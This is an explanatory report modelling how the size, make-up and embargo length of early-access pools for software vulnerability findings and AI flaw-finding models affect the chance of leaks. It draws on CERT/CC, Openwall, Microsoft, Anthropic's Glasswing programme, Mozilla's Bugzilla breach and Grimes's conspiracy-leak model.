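# How the size and make-up of early-access groups affect the risk of leaks

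## What early-access pools are and what can leak from them

An early-access pool is a group of organisations, called *recipients*, that get information about a software security flaw, or a tool for finding such flaws, before the public does. Software makers run these pools so that defenders can prepare before attackers learn of a flaw, and AI developers now do the same with models that can find flaws largely on their own. Adding a recipient helps protect more systems but also creates another way for the material to leak.

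### Why some defenders hear first

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is an error in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as crash a machine or take control of it. Attackers use a flaw by writing an exploit, which is code that triggers the error on purpose. The program's maker fixes the flaw with a patch, but the patch protects users only once they install it, and attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one. Attackers therefore tend to act first when everyone learns of a flaw at the same time. According to Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding*, a company post from November 2026, attackers can now get from a flaw to a working exploit within hours, while 38% of critical exposures from Microsoft's monthly patch release stay unpatched for more than five days.

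How early an organisation should hear about a flaw depends on what it can do with the information. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of flaws affecting many vendors, sets out the usual order in *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*. Whoever writes the patch hears first, because everyone downstream has to wait for it. Vendors that build the patched component into their own products can hear later, and so can the organisations that run those products. Infrastructure providers sometimes hear earlier if they can put a stopgap in place before a patch exists, especially where the flaw threatens the systems that would distribute the patch.

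Linux is a good example of why the middle group needs notice. Most people get Linux through a distribution, a packaged operating system such as Arch Linux or Rocky Linux, and each distribution has to build and ship the fix itself. If the fix were published without notice, users of the slower distributions would be exposed until theirs shipped it. Makers of security products can't patch Windows, but they need notice so that their products can block attacks on machines that have no patch yet. Microsoft therefore gives them technical details ahead of its monthly release.

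Early access to a flaw-finding tool gives defenders a head start over attackers who may later get similar tools. When Anthropic announced its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it said the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would use them for attacks. Two months later, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By that reasoning, attackers who get later models won't find the flaws that defenders fix in the meantime.

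### Embargoes, leaks and things that look like leaks

A *finding* is information about a flaw that is not yet public, with or without code that exploits it. An *embargo* is the agreed period during which recipients keep a finding secret. Embargoes are often short. The lowest tier of Microsoft's programme gets its information six hours before the patch, and *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, from the security project Openwall, sets a 14-day maximum for the project's Linux distribution mailing list. A tool has no patch day, so nothing fixes the end of its early-access period in advance. Restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos models has now lasted eight months, through several versions.

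A *leak* occurs when a finding, a tool or access to a tool passes to someone outside the pool without permission, whether by accident, theft or intent. An engineer who sends a report to the wrong address has leaked it, and so has a company whose ticket system an intruder copies. A recipient that shares its login for a restricted model with a firm outside the pool has leaked access, even if it sends no files. A software fix can also reveal a finding. Openwall forbids members of its Linux list from shipping a fix quietly during an embargo, because anyone who examines the new version could work out the flaw.

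A leak during an embargo is very useful to an attacker because someone has already found the flaw and judged it serious. Some recipients may also hold a proof of concept, a small program showing that the flaw can be exploited, which Microsoft occasionally supplies to help its partners test their defences. The leak spares the attacker this work and lets them start while no patch exists and most potential victims don't know about the flaw.

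*Independent rediscovery*, in which an outsider finds the same flaw without receiving anything from the pool, does the same damage as a leak. A faster patch helps against both, but cutting the number of recipients reduces only the risk of a leak.

It can be hard to tell whether an early attack came from a leak or an independent discovery. In July 2025, several Chinese hacking groups began exploiting a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-management software, the day before Microsoft planned to release the patch. Security experts quoted in The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) took the timing, and the number of groups acting at once, as signs of a leak from Microsoft's partner programme, and Microsoft investigated that possibility. But a researcher had demonstrated a SharePoint weakness at a hacking competition in Berlin in mid-May, so outsiders had known for seven weeks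 that SharePoint was worth searching for flaws. The suspicion of a leak is reasonable but unproven. Such cases will probably get harder to judge as capable flaw-finding models reach more people, because independent discovery will become a more plausible explanation for any early attack.

*Planned disclosure* is the release of a finding by those entitled to release it, normally together with the patch. It can also be partial. For flaws that were still unpatched in April 2026, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that reveal nothing about a document but let anyone check later that it existed in exactly that form. If the people running an embargo decide to end it early, that is not a leak either. CERT/CC notes that going public may be sensible once enough parties know different parts of the story.

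*Onward sharing* is when a recipient passes material to its own staff, contractors, suppliers or government. Whether this is a leak depends on the recipient's permission, and programmes differ a good deal in what they permit.

### What recipients hold

Recipients may get findings, such as the technical details that Microsoft sends to its partners. They may get a tool they can copy, such as the scanning software that Anthropic wrote for its Glasswing partners and now releases on request to trusted security teams. Or they may get access to a tool that the developer hosts, such as Mythos Preview, which partners use through Anthropic's or a cloud company's servers without having a copy of the model.

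### How large the pools are

Existing pools range from a couple of dozen recipients to well over a thousand.

| Pool | Recipients | What they receive | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openwall's linux-distros list | 20 Linux distributions; 24 members with the other operating systems | Findings | July 2025 | Openwall |
| Microsoft Active Protections Program | About 100 security companies | Findings | August 2025 | The Wire China |
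| Project Glasswing at launch | About 50 organisations | Hosted access | April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Project Glasswing, expanded | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Hosted access | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| Vendors that CERT/CC notified about Log4j | 1,643 vendors | A finding | December 2021 | CERT/CC |

CERT/CC contacted 1,643 vendors about Log4j, a free logging component built into an enormous number of Java products, and is fairly sure that it still missed some affected vendors. That count is a good measure of how many organisations one flaw can concern, but we can learn little from it about how many can keep a secret, because the main Log4j flaw was already public and under attack when most vendors heard about it in December 2021.

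Pool size is also a poor guide to reach. The linux-distros list is the smallest in the table, yet the Linux kernel runs on most of the world's servers. Glasswing is larger, and Anthropic chose its members for their reach. It estimates that, for most of the organisations that joined in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### The growth of Project Glasswing

Glasswing shows how quickly a restricted pool can widen. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 with eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how organisations lobbied for access over the next two months. Meanwhile, OpenAI was vetting researchers and organisations for a similar scheme.

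The June expansion added power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware companies. It brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), but Anthropic declined to name the new members. Some are public bodies. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access. Outsiders therefore know roughly how big the pool was but can't check much of its make-up.

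According to the release history in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the US government suspended all access to the successor model, Mythos 5, under export-control rules after its June launch, and Anthropic later restored access for a set of US organisations. The pool widened through a security product in August, when Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that customers on its Enterprise plan could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests patches. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* presents this as building on Glasswing, whose membership had been small.

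On 6 October 2026, Anthropic folded Glasswing into something much broader. The new scheme, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out, has three tiers, and all of them now include Mythos 5.2, the version that Anthropic released in November:

- Defense Access is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking reported flaws. Organisations and individuals can apply, there is no default limit on an organisation's approved users, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
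- Red Team Access is for teams that attack systems with the owner's permission in order to test them. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 approved users each.
- Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on the most critical systems, such as power grids and the networks that carry payments between banks. The limit is 25 approved users per organisation, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move to this tier.

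The pool began with about 50 chosen institutions, and now an independent bug hunter with a paid subscription can apply to join. Anthropic relaxes the model's safeguards by different amounts in different tiers. It also sells the same underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work, so the pool now mainly restricts who can use the model for that work. Anthropic expects to widen access much further. In June it wrote that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced tools.

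### One pool for the tool, many for the findings

The number of Glasswing members shows how many organisations could leak access to the model, but not how many know about any particular flaw. This is the main difference between a tool programme and Microsoft's or Openwall's. A finding sent to the linux-distros list reaches every member, so the pool for the programme and the pool for the finding are nearly the same. A Glasswing partner that scans its own code need not show the result to the other partners. Anthropic asked partners to share information and best practices only "to the extent they're able".

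By early June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, an average of about 200 each. If they had shared everything with each other, about 50 organisations would have known about each flaw. A bank that finds a flaw in payment software it wrote and runs itself can instead fix it without telling any other partner. Even then, other organisations may know about the flaw. Some partners brought in third parties to help sort and check what the model found, and Anthropic by default keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days to watch for misuse, so it may also have a copy of the finding.

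More people learn about flaws in shared code. A partner that finds one in the Linux kernel has to report it to the kernel's security team, and it may then go to the linux-distros list, whose members may have no connection to Glasswing. Findings from the same tool can therefore be known to anywhere from one company to dozens. A leak of access is more open-ended than a leak of a finding, because an outsider with a working login can look for new flaws in anybody's software.

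### Four features of a pool

CERT/CC treats the number of recipients, along with the length of the embargo, as a main driver of leaks. The number of people within each recipient organisation also matters, because they handle the material. If all of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations filled 25 seats each, about 5,000 people would have access to the least restricted tier. Recipients also differ in security maturity, meaning how well they protect what they receive and how used they are to keeping this kind of secret. CERT/CC observes that a broader audience is more likely to include parties who have never handled embargoed information. Recipients are also subject to different jurisdictions, some of which require companies to report flaws to the state. At least 19 of Microsoft's roughly 100 partners are Chinese companies, and a 2021 Chinese regulation requires firms to report flaws to a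 government ministry within 48 hours of discovering them.

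## How leak risk adds up over recipients, time and findings

Suppose each party that knows about a flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it before the patch comes out. CERT/CC uses that figure to show how small risks add up. Two parties both keep the secret with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and N parties with probability 0.999 to the power N. The chance of at least one leak is 1 minus that probability, which is about 1% for 10 parties, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. For the 1,643 vendors that CERT/CC notified about Log4j, it would have been about 81% if the flaw had still been secret.

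CERT/CC picked 1 in 1,000 as an example and acknowledges that the real chance is hard to measure. The method is better established. Engineers use it for machines that stop when any single part fails. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, gives the general rule that the reliability of a system of independent components is the product of the components' reliabilities. An early-access pool resembles such a machine because every recipient has to keep the secret.

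That rule holds only if leaks are independent, meaning that a leak at one recipient doesn't change the odds of a leak at another. They aren't independent if, say, 100 recipients use the same supplier and an intruder gets into all of them through it. In the extreme case where the 100 can only leak together, the chance of a leak is 0.1% rather than 10%, but any leak would involve all 100. In practice, a shared supplier usually adds to the risks each recipient already has, so the total risk goes up.

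CERT/CC's guide also says that the probability of a leak "increases exponentially with the number of parties involved", which is wrong, although its arithmetic is right. The chance that nobody leaks falls exponentially, since each new party multiplies it by 0.999, but the chance of a leak rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off. The first party adds 0.1 percentage points and the thousandth adds less than 0.04, because by then somebody else has probably leaked already. It takes about 693 parties for the chance of a leak to reach 50% and about 4,600 for it to reach 99%.

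Doubling a small pool roughly doubles the risk of a leak, whether it grows from 5 to 10 recipients or from 50 to 100. If risk grew exponentially instead, small pools would carry almost no risk and risk would rise sharply above some size, so the difference matters when deciding how big a pool should be.

### Adding time

A fixed chance per case takes no account of how long the case lasts. To bring in time, we need a *leak rate*, written λ: the expected number of leaks per recipient per unit of time. Divide a period of length T into n short slices. One recipient leaks in any given slice with probability of about λT/n, so it gets through all of them without leaking with probability (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λT), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Multiplying together N recipients with the same rate gives exp(−NλT), and the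 cumulative leak probability is

P(T) = 1 − exp(−NλT).

The product NλT is the expected number of leaks. When it is below about 0.1, the chance of at least one leak is approximately equal to it.

The examples below assume a leak rate of 1% per recipient per year. This is a round number to simplify the arithmetic, and the rate in real programmes could be well above or below it. Over three months, 50 recipients produce 50 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.125 expected leaks, or a 12% chance of at least one. With 200 recipients, the expected number is 0.5 and the chance is 39%.

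| Recipients | 14 days | 3 months | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 12% | 39% |
| 200 | 7.4% | 39% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 92% | over 99.9% |

An error in the leak rate λ affects the estimate as much as the same percentage error in the number of recipients. For 200 recipients over three months, a rate of 0.1% per recipient per year gives a 5% chance of a leak, and a rate of 10% gives a 99% chance. An organiser with an exact membership list can therefore estimate the risk only roughly if the leak rate is uncertain.

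Research on conspiracy theories uses the same kind of model. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used it to examine how long a large group of conspirators could stay quiet. He writes p for the chance that one person leaks in one unit of time, and takes 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ as the leak rate of the whole group. This is close to Np when Np is small but too low otherwise, so it works best with short units of time. For 200 recipients at 1% a year, using the year as the unit gives a group rate of 0.87 a year instead of about 2, and a three-month risk of 19%, half the correct figure. Counting in weeks nearly removes the error, and using Nλ directly avoids it.

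### Trading recipients against time

N and T enter the formula only as a product, so having four times as many recipients for a quarter of the time carries the same risk. Fifty recipients for a year, 200 for three months and 2,600 for a week each come to about 50 recipient-years, which gives a 39% chance of a leak at the assumed rate.

A larger pool can therefore look safer than a smaller one if it holds findings for less time. If all of Microsoft's roughly 100 partners heard about a flaw six hours before the patch, the total would be 25 recipient-days. If the 24 members of Openwall's list held a finding for the full 14 days, the total would be 336. Assuming each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of a leak is 0.07% for the partners and 0.9% for the list.

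Two groups with the same chance of a leak can still face different harm, because a longer embargo gives the attacker more time before the patch arrives. If a leak is equally likely at any point in the embargo, it happens about halfway through on average. When the risk is small, the attacker's expected head start is therefore about NλT × T/2, which is proportional to the number of recipients and to the square of the embargo's length. In the example above, both pools have a 39% chance of a leak, but if one happens, the attacker has about 200 days on average with the 50-recipient, one-year pool and about 50 days with the 200-recipient, three-month pool.

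That is a good argument for CERT/CC's advice to keep embargoes short, which it calls a more reliable way to cut the risk than limiting the number of parties. CERT/CC's own reason is more practical. When a flaw is in a widely used component, the coordinator can't choose how many vendors are affected and can't notify only half of them. CERT/CC also warns against rushing, because an incomplete or incorrect patch reduces trust.

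Trading recipients against time assumes a constant leak rate. Under that assumption, a recipient is as likely to leak on the last day as on the first, and a year without a leak doesn't change the chance of one in the next week. Real rates may well rise towards patch day, as more staff build and test the fix. NIST's handbook also covers processes whose rate changes over time, for which one adds up the rate over the period instead of multiplying it by T.

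Some leak risk comes from the handover itself and has little to do with how long the embargo lasts. For example, a coordinator may mistype an address, or a vendor may publish its advisory on the wrong day. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, says that when vendors make details public before there is a fix, they do so in many cases by accident. Some of these accidents probably depend more on how many organisations handle the material than on how many days they have it.

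To include this, give each recipient a one-off chance q of leaking, on top of the rate:

P(T) = 1 − exp(−N(q + λT)).

If q is CERT/CC's 1 in 1,000 and λ stays at 1% a year, sharing with 50 recipients for a year carries a 42% risk and sharing with 200 for three months carries a 50% risk, so the two are no longer equal. The effect is much bigger for very short embargoes. The risk rises from 0.07% to nearly 10% for Microsoft's 100 partners and from 0.9% to 3.3% for Openwall's 24 members, so Microsoft's group now has the higher risk of the two.

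So whether it is safe to give a hundred companies a few hours' notice depends mostly on a quantity that the simple formula leaves out. To estimate it, we would need to know how many leaks have happened and when in the embargo each one occurred, for embargoes of different lengths.

### Unequal recipients and growing pools

Recipients don't all leak at the same rate. If recipient 1 has rate λ₁, recipient 2 has rate λ₂ and so on, the exponents add when we multiply the probabilities of silence, and the sum of the rates takes the place of Nλ:

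P(T) = 1 − exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N)T).

Auburn University's *Dynamic Models*, a set of course notes on reliability, gives the average wait for the first failure as 1 divided by this sum. At 1% a year each, 50 recipients would average two years before the first leak, and 200 would average six months. The rates still add if they change over time. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001) gives the failure rate of a series system as the sum of its components' rates, regardless of how their failures are distributed.

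One careless recipient can therefore add as much risk as a whole pool of careful ones. Forty-nine organisations at 0.5% a year each and one at 25% add up to 49.5% a year, almost the same as fifty at 1%. Removing the careless one would halve the risk, whereas removing any other would barely change it. The number of recipients is a good measure of risk only if newcomers are about as careful as existing members.

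Uncertainty about the leak rate affects the risk differently from variation among recipients. Suppose half of a 200-member pool leaks at 0.1% a year and half at 1.9%. The average is 1%, and the three-month risk is 39%, as before. Now suppose all 200 have the same rate, which is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The risk is then about 5% in one case and 61% in the other, which averages to 33%. Using the average rate in the formula therefore slightly overstates the chance of a leak. When the shared rate is unknown, a year without a leak also makes the low rate more likely.

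When the pool changes size during the period, we need the number of recipients at each moment, N(t):

P(T) = 1 − exp(−λ ∫₀ᵀ N(t) dt).

The integral is the total number of recipient-years, which is the area under a graph of pool size against time. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) fixed his earlier model, which had used the formula for a constant group even where the group's size varied. The curves in the corrected version only rise, because a leak can't be undone.

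Project Glasswing, for example, grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 on 2 June 2026, 56 days after its launch. This calculation runs to 6 October, when the broader scheme replaced the project, and ignores the suspension of Mythos 5. Fifty recipients for 56 days make 7.7 recipient-years, and 200 for the next 126 days make 69. At the assumed 1% a year per recipient, the chance of at least one leak over the six months is 54%.

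| Pool over 26 weeks | Recipient-years | Chance of a leak at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 throughout | 25 | 22% |
| 50 for 8 weeks, then 200 | 77 | 54% |
| As above, but the 150 join evenly over 8 weeks | 65 | 48% |
| 200 throughout | 100 | 63% |

The gradual version is more realistic, because each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Even so, most of the risk comes after the expansion, since the first eight weeks account for only 7.7 of the recipient-years.

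Staging helps much more when the large group comes in near the end. CERT/CC's usual order, with the patch writers first, has this effect. If 5 organisations write the fix and 95 others have to ship it, telling all 100 on the first day of a 90-day embargo gives 9,000 recipient-days and a 22% chance of a leak. Telling the 95 only 14 days before the embargo ends still gives them two weeks to prepare, and it reduces the total to 1,780 recipient-days and the chance of a leak to just under 5%.

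N(t) shouldn't automatically go down when an organisation leaves. Cutting off its logins ends its access to a hosted model, but anyone there who has read a finding can still leak it until it becomes public.

### When one leak is not the whole of the damage

All of these formulas give the chance of *at least one* leak. That is the right quantity for Grimes, because a single leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. It is often right for an embargo too, because one post on a public forum ends the secrecy for everybody.

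But many leaks do less harm than that. An engineer who mentions a flaw to a friend at another security company has leaked it, but the leak will probably do no harm. If only one leak in five reaches somebody who would use it, the rate of harmful leaks is λ/5. For 200 recipients over three months, the risk of a harmful leak is then under 10%, compared with 39% for a leak of any kind. An estimate of λ is of little use without a definition of what counts as a leak.

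In other cases, later leaks can add to the harm. If one criminal group gets a login to a flaw-finding model, a second group with another login can do further damage. The expected number of leaks, NλT, is then the better measure, and it doesn't level off as recipients are added. Going from 1,000 recipients to 1,100 over a year at the assumed rate hardly changes the chance of at least one leak, which is already above 99.9%, but it raises the expected number of leaks from 10 to 11. CERT/CC's point that it can be sensible to go public once a case gets complex enough is reasonable for a single finding, but it would be a bad argument for letting anyone who asks use a dangerous tool.

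Organisers can also limit the damage by sharing only part of the secret in advance. FIRST describes announcing that a flaw exists, which product it affects and when details will follow, while leaving out anything that would help someone exploit it. This is common when a flaw affects many vendors and confidentiality is hard to maintain. For example, on 28 April 2016 the project behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced that it would release fixes for several high-severity flaws five days later. Thousands of organisations could then get their staff ready without learning the details of the flaws.

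### Many findings at once

The discussion so far has assumed that the pool has one secret to keep, but flaw-finding models produce many. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings in 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, according to a message archived by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, the disclosure dashboard of Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 findings in 680 projects, with 629 patched. The number of reported findings without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500 in under six months.

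How the number of findings, K, affects the risk depends on how findings leak. They may leak one at a time, for instance through a misdirected email about a particular bug. If every recipient holds every finding, and λ is now the rate at which one recipient leaks one particular finding, the expected number of leaks is KNλT, which is proportional to K. The number of different findings that leak is slightly smaller, because two recipients may leak the same one.

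An intruder may instead copy a recipient's whole store. The chance that this happens to at least one recipient in the pool is 1 − exp(−NλT), where λ is the rate of such breaches per recipient. This chance doesn't depend on K, which affects only how much the intruder gets.

Suppose 50 recipients each hold the same 100 findings for three months, and the rate is 1% a year for both separate leaks and whole-store breaches. The expected number of findings that escape is about 12 either way. If findings leak separately, some escape is practically certain, and the total will usually be between 6 and 18. With whole-store breaches, there is an 88% chance that nothing escapes and a 12% chance that all 100 findings do. An organiser whose risk comes from whole-store breaches could therefore run the programme several times without a leak and wrongly conclude that the arrangements are safe.

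A breach at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shows how one compromised account can expose many findings. According to the FAQ to Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015), an intruder got into the account of a user with access to restricted entries in Mozilla's bug tracker, probably because the user had reused a password that had leaked from another site. The intruder read 185 non-public entries, 53 of which described severe vulnerabilities.

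Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the 53 vulnerabilities in the released version of Firefox when the intruder read about them, so those were of little use. The other 10 stayed open after that, two for less than a week, five for between 7 and 36 days, and three for 131, 157 and 335 days. Mozilla knows of an attack that used one of these 10 to collect private data from Firefox users visiting a Russian news site.

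So K should count the findings that are still unpatched, which depends on how fast people fix them. A recipient that takes in 10 findings a week and fixes each within two weeks has about 20 open at any time. If each fix takes 13 weeks, roughly the 90 days that the software industry conventionally allows before disclosure, it has about 130, and a thief gets more than six times as many. Slow patching leaves each finding at risk for longer and exposes more findings in every breach. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a severe bug from Mythos Preview at two weeks, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down its reports because they couldn't keep up. The growing backlog suggests that many findings wait much longer than two weeks.

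The Mozilla intruder also had access for a long time. Mozilla disclosed the breach in September 2015 and confirmed access going back to September 2014, with some signs of it from a year earlier. An intruder who stays that long can read new findings as they arrive, as well as those already stored, so the formula for a single theft understates the loss.

In its announcement, Mozilla said it was making break-ins harder, allowing fewer opportunities for them, and reducing what an intruder could get. These aims correspond closely to λ, N and K. Mozilla required two-factor authentication, cut the number of privileged users and limited what each could do.

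### Sending each finding only to those who can fix it

Limiting what each recipient holds reduces the risk of leaks without removing anyone from the programme. If each finding goes to m recipients out of N, the expected number of leaks falls from KNλT to KmλT. Sending a finding to 5 organisations instead of all 200 for three months cuts its chance of leaking from 39% to a little over 1%. The chance of a breach somewhere in the pool is still 39%, because all 200 members still hold something, but the average member holds one-fortieth as many findings.

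The early Glasswing partners found an average of about 200 severe flaws each. A breach at an average partner would have exposed about that many if each partner had kept its findings to itself, but more than 10,000 if all of them had put their findings in a shared database.

Anthropic follows the narrower pattern when it reports open-source flaws, sending each report to the maintainers of the affected software. It has reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, an average of between 7 and 8 per project. Sending every finding to all 680 projects would have created almost 3.5 million copies instead of 5,087, counting each project as one recipient.

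Security firms and Anthropic also hold findings, as well as maintainers. By November, six outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings for Anthropic, over 1,000 per firm on average, and Anthropic had a list of 37,966 candidates, most of which nobody had yet checked. If every organisation leaked its whole store at the same rate, the expected number of findings lost would be proportional to the total number held. The six firms together would then account for more of the risk than all 680 projects, and Anthropic's own list would add to it. These cumulative totals include some flaws that have since been patched, so they overstate what a thief could use today. A professional security firm is also presumably harder to break into than a project run by two volunteers. But the average firm has handled about 140 times as many findings as the average project, so its leak rate would have to be about 140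 times lower for the expected loss to be the same.

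## Counting people: staff, contractors and onward sharing

A leak rate for a whole organisation covers two different kinds of risk. An intruder who copies a company's ticket system gets the findings in it whether five employees could open them or five hundred. But an employee who sells a finding, or attaches it to the wrong email, is one of however many people had access, and each extra person adds another chance of that happening. We can separate the two by writing an organisation's leak rate as

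λ = s + np,

where n is the number of people with access, p is the rate at which one person leaks, and s covers everything that doesn't depend on headcount.

If s is small, the number of organisations hardly matters. Ten companies with 100 cleared staff each carry about the same risk as 200 companies with five each, because both pools contain 1,000 people. An organiser who counted only companies would think the second pool was 20 times as risky. Seat limits therefore matter too. A company that fills the 75 seats of Anthropic's Red Team tier has three times the personal risk of one that fills the 25 seats of the Specialized tier, if their staff are equally careful.

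Headcounts are harder to get than membership lists. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, who thought thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview in its first weeks. That would average at least 40 people at each of the roughly 50 organisations, but Lindner's estimate is an outsider's guess. Even with an exact headcount, we would still need a value for p to estimate the risk of a leak.

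### Grimes's model of secrets kept by N people

The best-known attempt to estimate p comes from the first version of Grimes's conspiracy model. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know how long a very large group could hide something like a faked moon landing. Here p is one person's chance of exposing the secret in a given year, by accident or on purpose, and the hazard of a group of N people, meaning its expected number of exposures per year, is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that the secret is out after t years is then

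L(t) = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]),

which is the exponential model with people in place of organisations.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out:

| Secret | People | Years kept | p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's collection of internet users' data | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
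| Unsound forensic testing at the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

He assumes the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out. Setting L to 0.5 gives a hazard of ln 2 divided by the number of years, which is about 0.116 a year for a secret that lasted six years. For PRISM, with 30,000 people, this hazard gives a p of 1 − (1 − 0.116)^(1/30,000), or about 4 in a million.

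Where the records were unclear, Grimes mostly chose numbers that make people look better at keeping secrets. The 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff, though far fewer would have known about PRISM. The 6,700 comes from recent staffing of the whole US Public Health Service, though the Tuskegee study belonged to one much smaller division. He then used the lowest of the three values of p for his predictions. With that value, a group needs to have no more than about 2,500 members to keep the risk of exposure below 5% for five years, and no more than about 1,250 for ten years.

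These choices suit Grimes's purpose, because his argument that huge conspiracies would fail is stronger if it holds even for unusually discreet conspirators. But they are unsuitable for planning an early-access pool, because a value of p that is too low makes the pool look safer than it is.

### The error that readers found

The 2016 paper also covered groups that shrink over time, and that part was wrong. In one example, 5,000 conspirators took part in a single event and then gradually died. The calculated chance that the secret had come out rose to 38% after 29 years and then started to fall. Three days after publication, nmrqip (2016) pointed out in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that this is impossible, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again.

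The curve fell because Grimes had applied a formula for groups of constant size to a shrinking group. He accepted the point, and the journal published his correction on 1 March.

Grimes originally estimated that the risk for a single event rose above 5% once about 650 people were involved, with no time limit. In the correction, Grimes gives about 1,328 people, but this figure covers only the first ten years, so the increase does not mean that secrets are easier to keep than the original paper suggested.

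In the same thread, Martin Robbins went further, arguing that without the faulty part, the paper had only a textbook formula and a value of p from three cases, which he considered far too few. The paper's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that the main results were unaffected because they assumed a constant group. Bauch was right about the results, but Robbins had the better argument about using p outside the paper.

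### Does the model carry over?

If 50 organisations each have 20 cleared people, Grimes's formula gives a 0.4% chance of at least one leak among these 1,000 people over a year with the lowest value of p, and a 20% chance with the highest. Most organisers would readily accept a 0.4% risk but hesitate over 20%. To keep the risk below 5% for the year, an organiser could clear about 12,500 people at the lowest value of p, but only about 210 at the highest.

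PRISM and the FBI's testing both stayed secret for six years, so the two groups have the same hazard, and the 60-fold range in p comes entirely from the headcounts of 30,000 for PRISM and 500 for the FBI. Both headcounts are staff totals. If only 300 people at the NSA had known about PRISM, p would be about 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, higher than the FBI figure. The FBI scandal directly involved 28 hair analysts, and if only they had known, p would be 0.4% a year. At that rate, our 1,000 people would have a 99% chance of a leak.

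The three cases also give no sign that bigger groups leak sooner. The group of 500 lasted as long as the group of 30,000, and the group of 6,700 lasted about four times as long as either. Three cases are too few to show that headcount doesn't matter, but the model assumes that risk is proportional to headcount, and the data behind p don't test that assumption.

Even with exact headcounts, how long one secret lasted is weak evidence of how likely it was to come out, because luck can preserve a high-hazard secret for years or expose a low-hazard one in its first month. If the hazard is constant and the secret comes out after six years, a 90% confidence interval for the hazard runs from about 0.009 to 0.5 a year, a 58-fold range. Grimes's lowest value is therefore not a true lower bound, since it holds only if the conspirators hadn't been unlucky.

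All three secrets came out, which could make the estimates too high. Secrets that never came out would lower the average, but we can't count them. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias and thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. That may be true of his lowest value, but it is harder to say for p in general.

Motives for leaking also differ. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study and Frederic Whitehurst exposed the FBI's laboratory. Each revealed something he considered wrong, and Whitehurst had first written hundreds of letters to his superiors. An engineer who knows about an unpatched flaw in a web browser has little reason of that kind to make it public, but does have information that criminals and governments will pay for, which most people who knew about Tuskegee did not. These differences affect the risk of a leak in opposite directions,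 and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Whistleblowers also want the public to know, so their leaks are easy to count, unlike thefts, which the thief tries to keep secret. A value of p based on whistleblowing would therefore miss the leaks that matter most to an early-access programme, even if it were accurate for whistleblowing.

The formula itself causes trouble in large pools. Since 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so the model never allows more than one expected leak a year. No pool, however large or careless, can then have more than a 63% chance of a leak in its first year. The simpler hazard Np has no such ceiling:

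| People with access for a year | Lowest p | Highest p, Grimes's formula | Highest p, using Np |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 20% | 22% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 51% | 71% |
| 20,000 | 8% | 63% | 99% |

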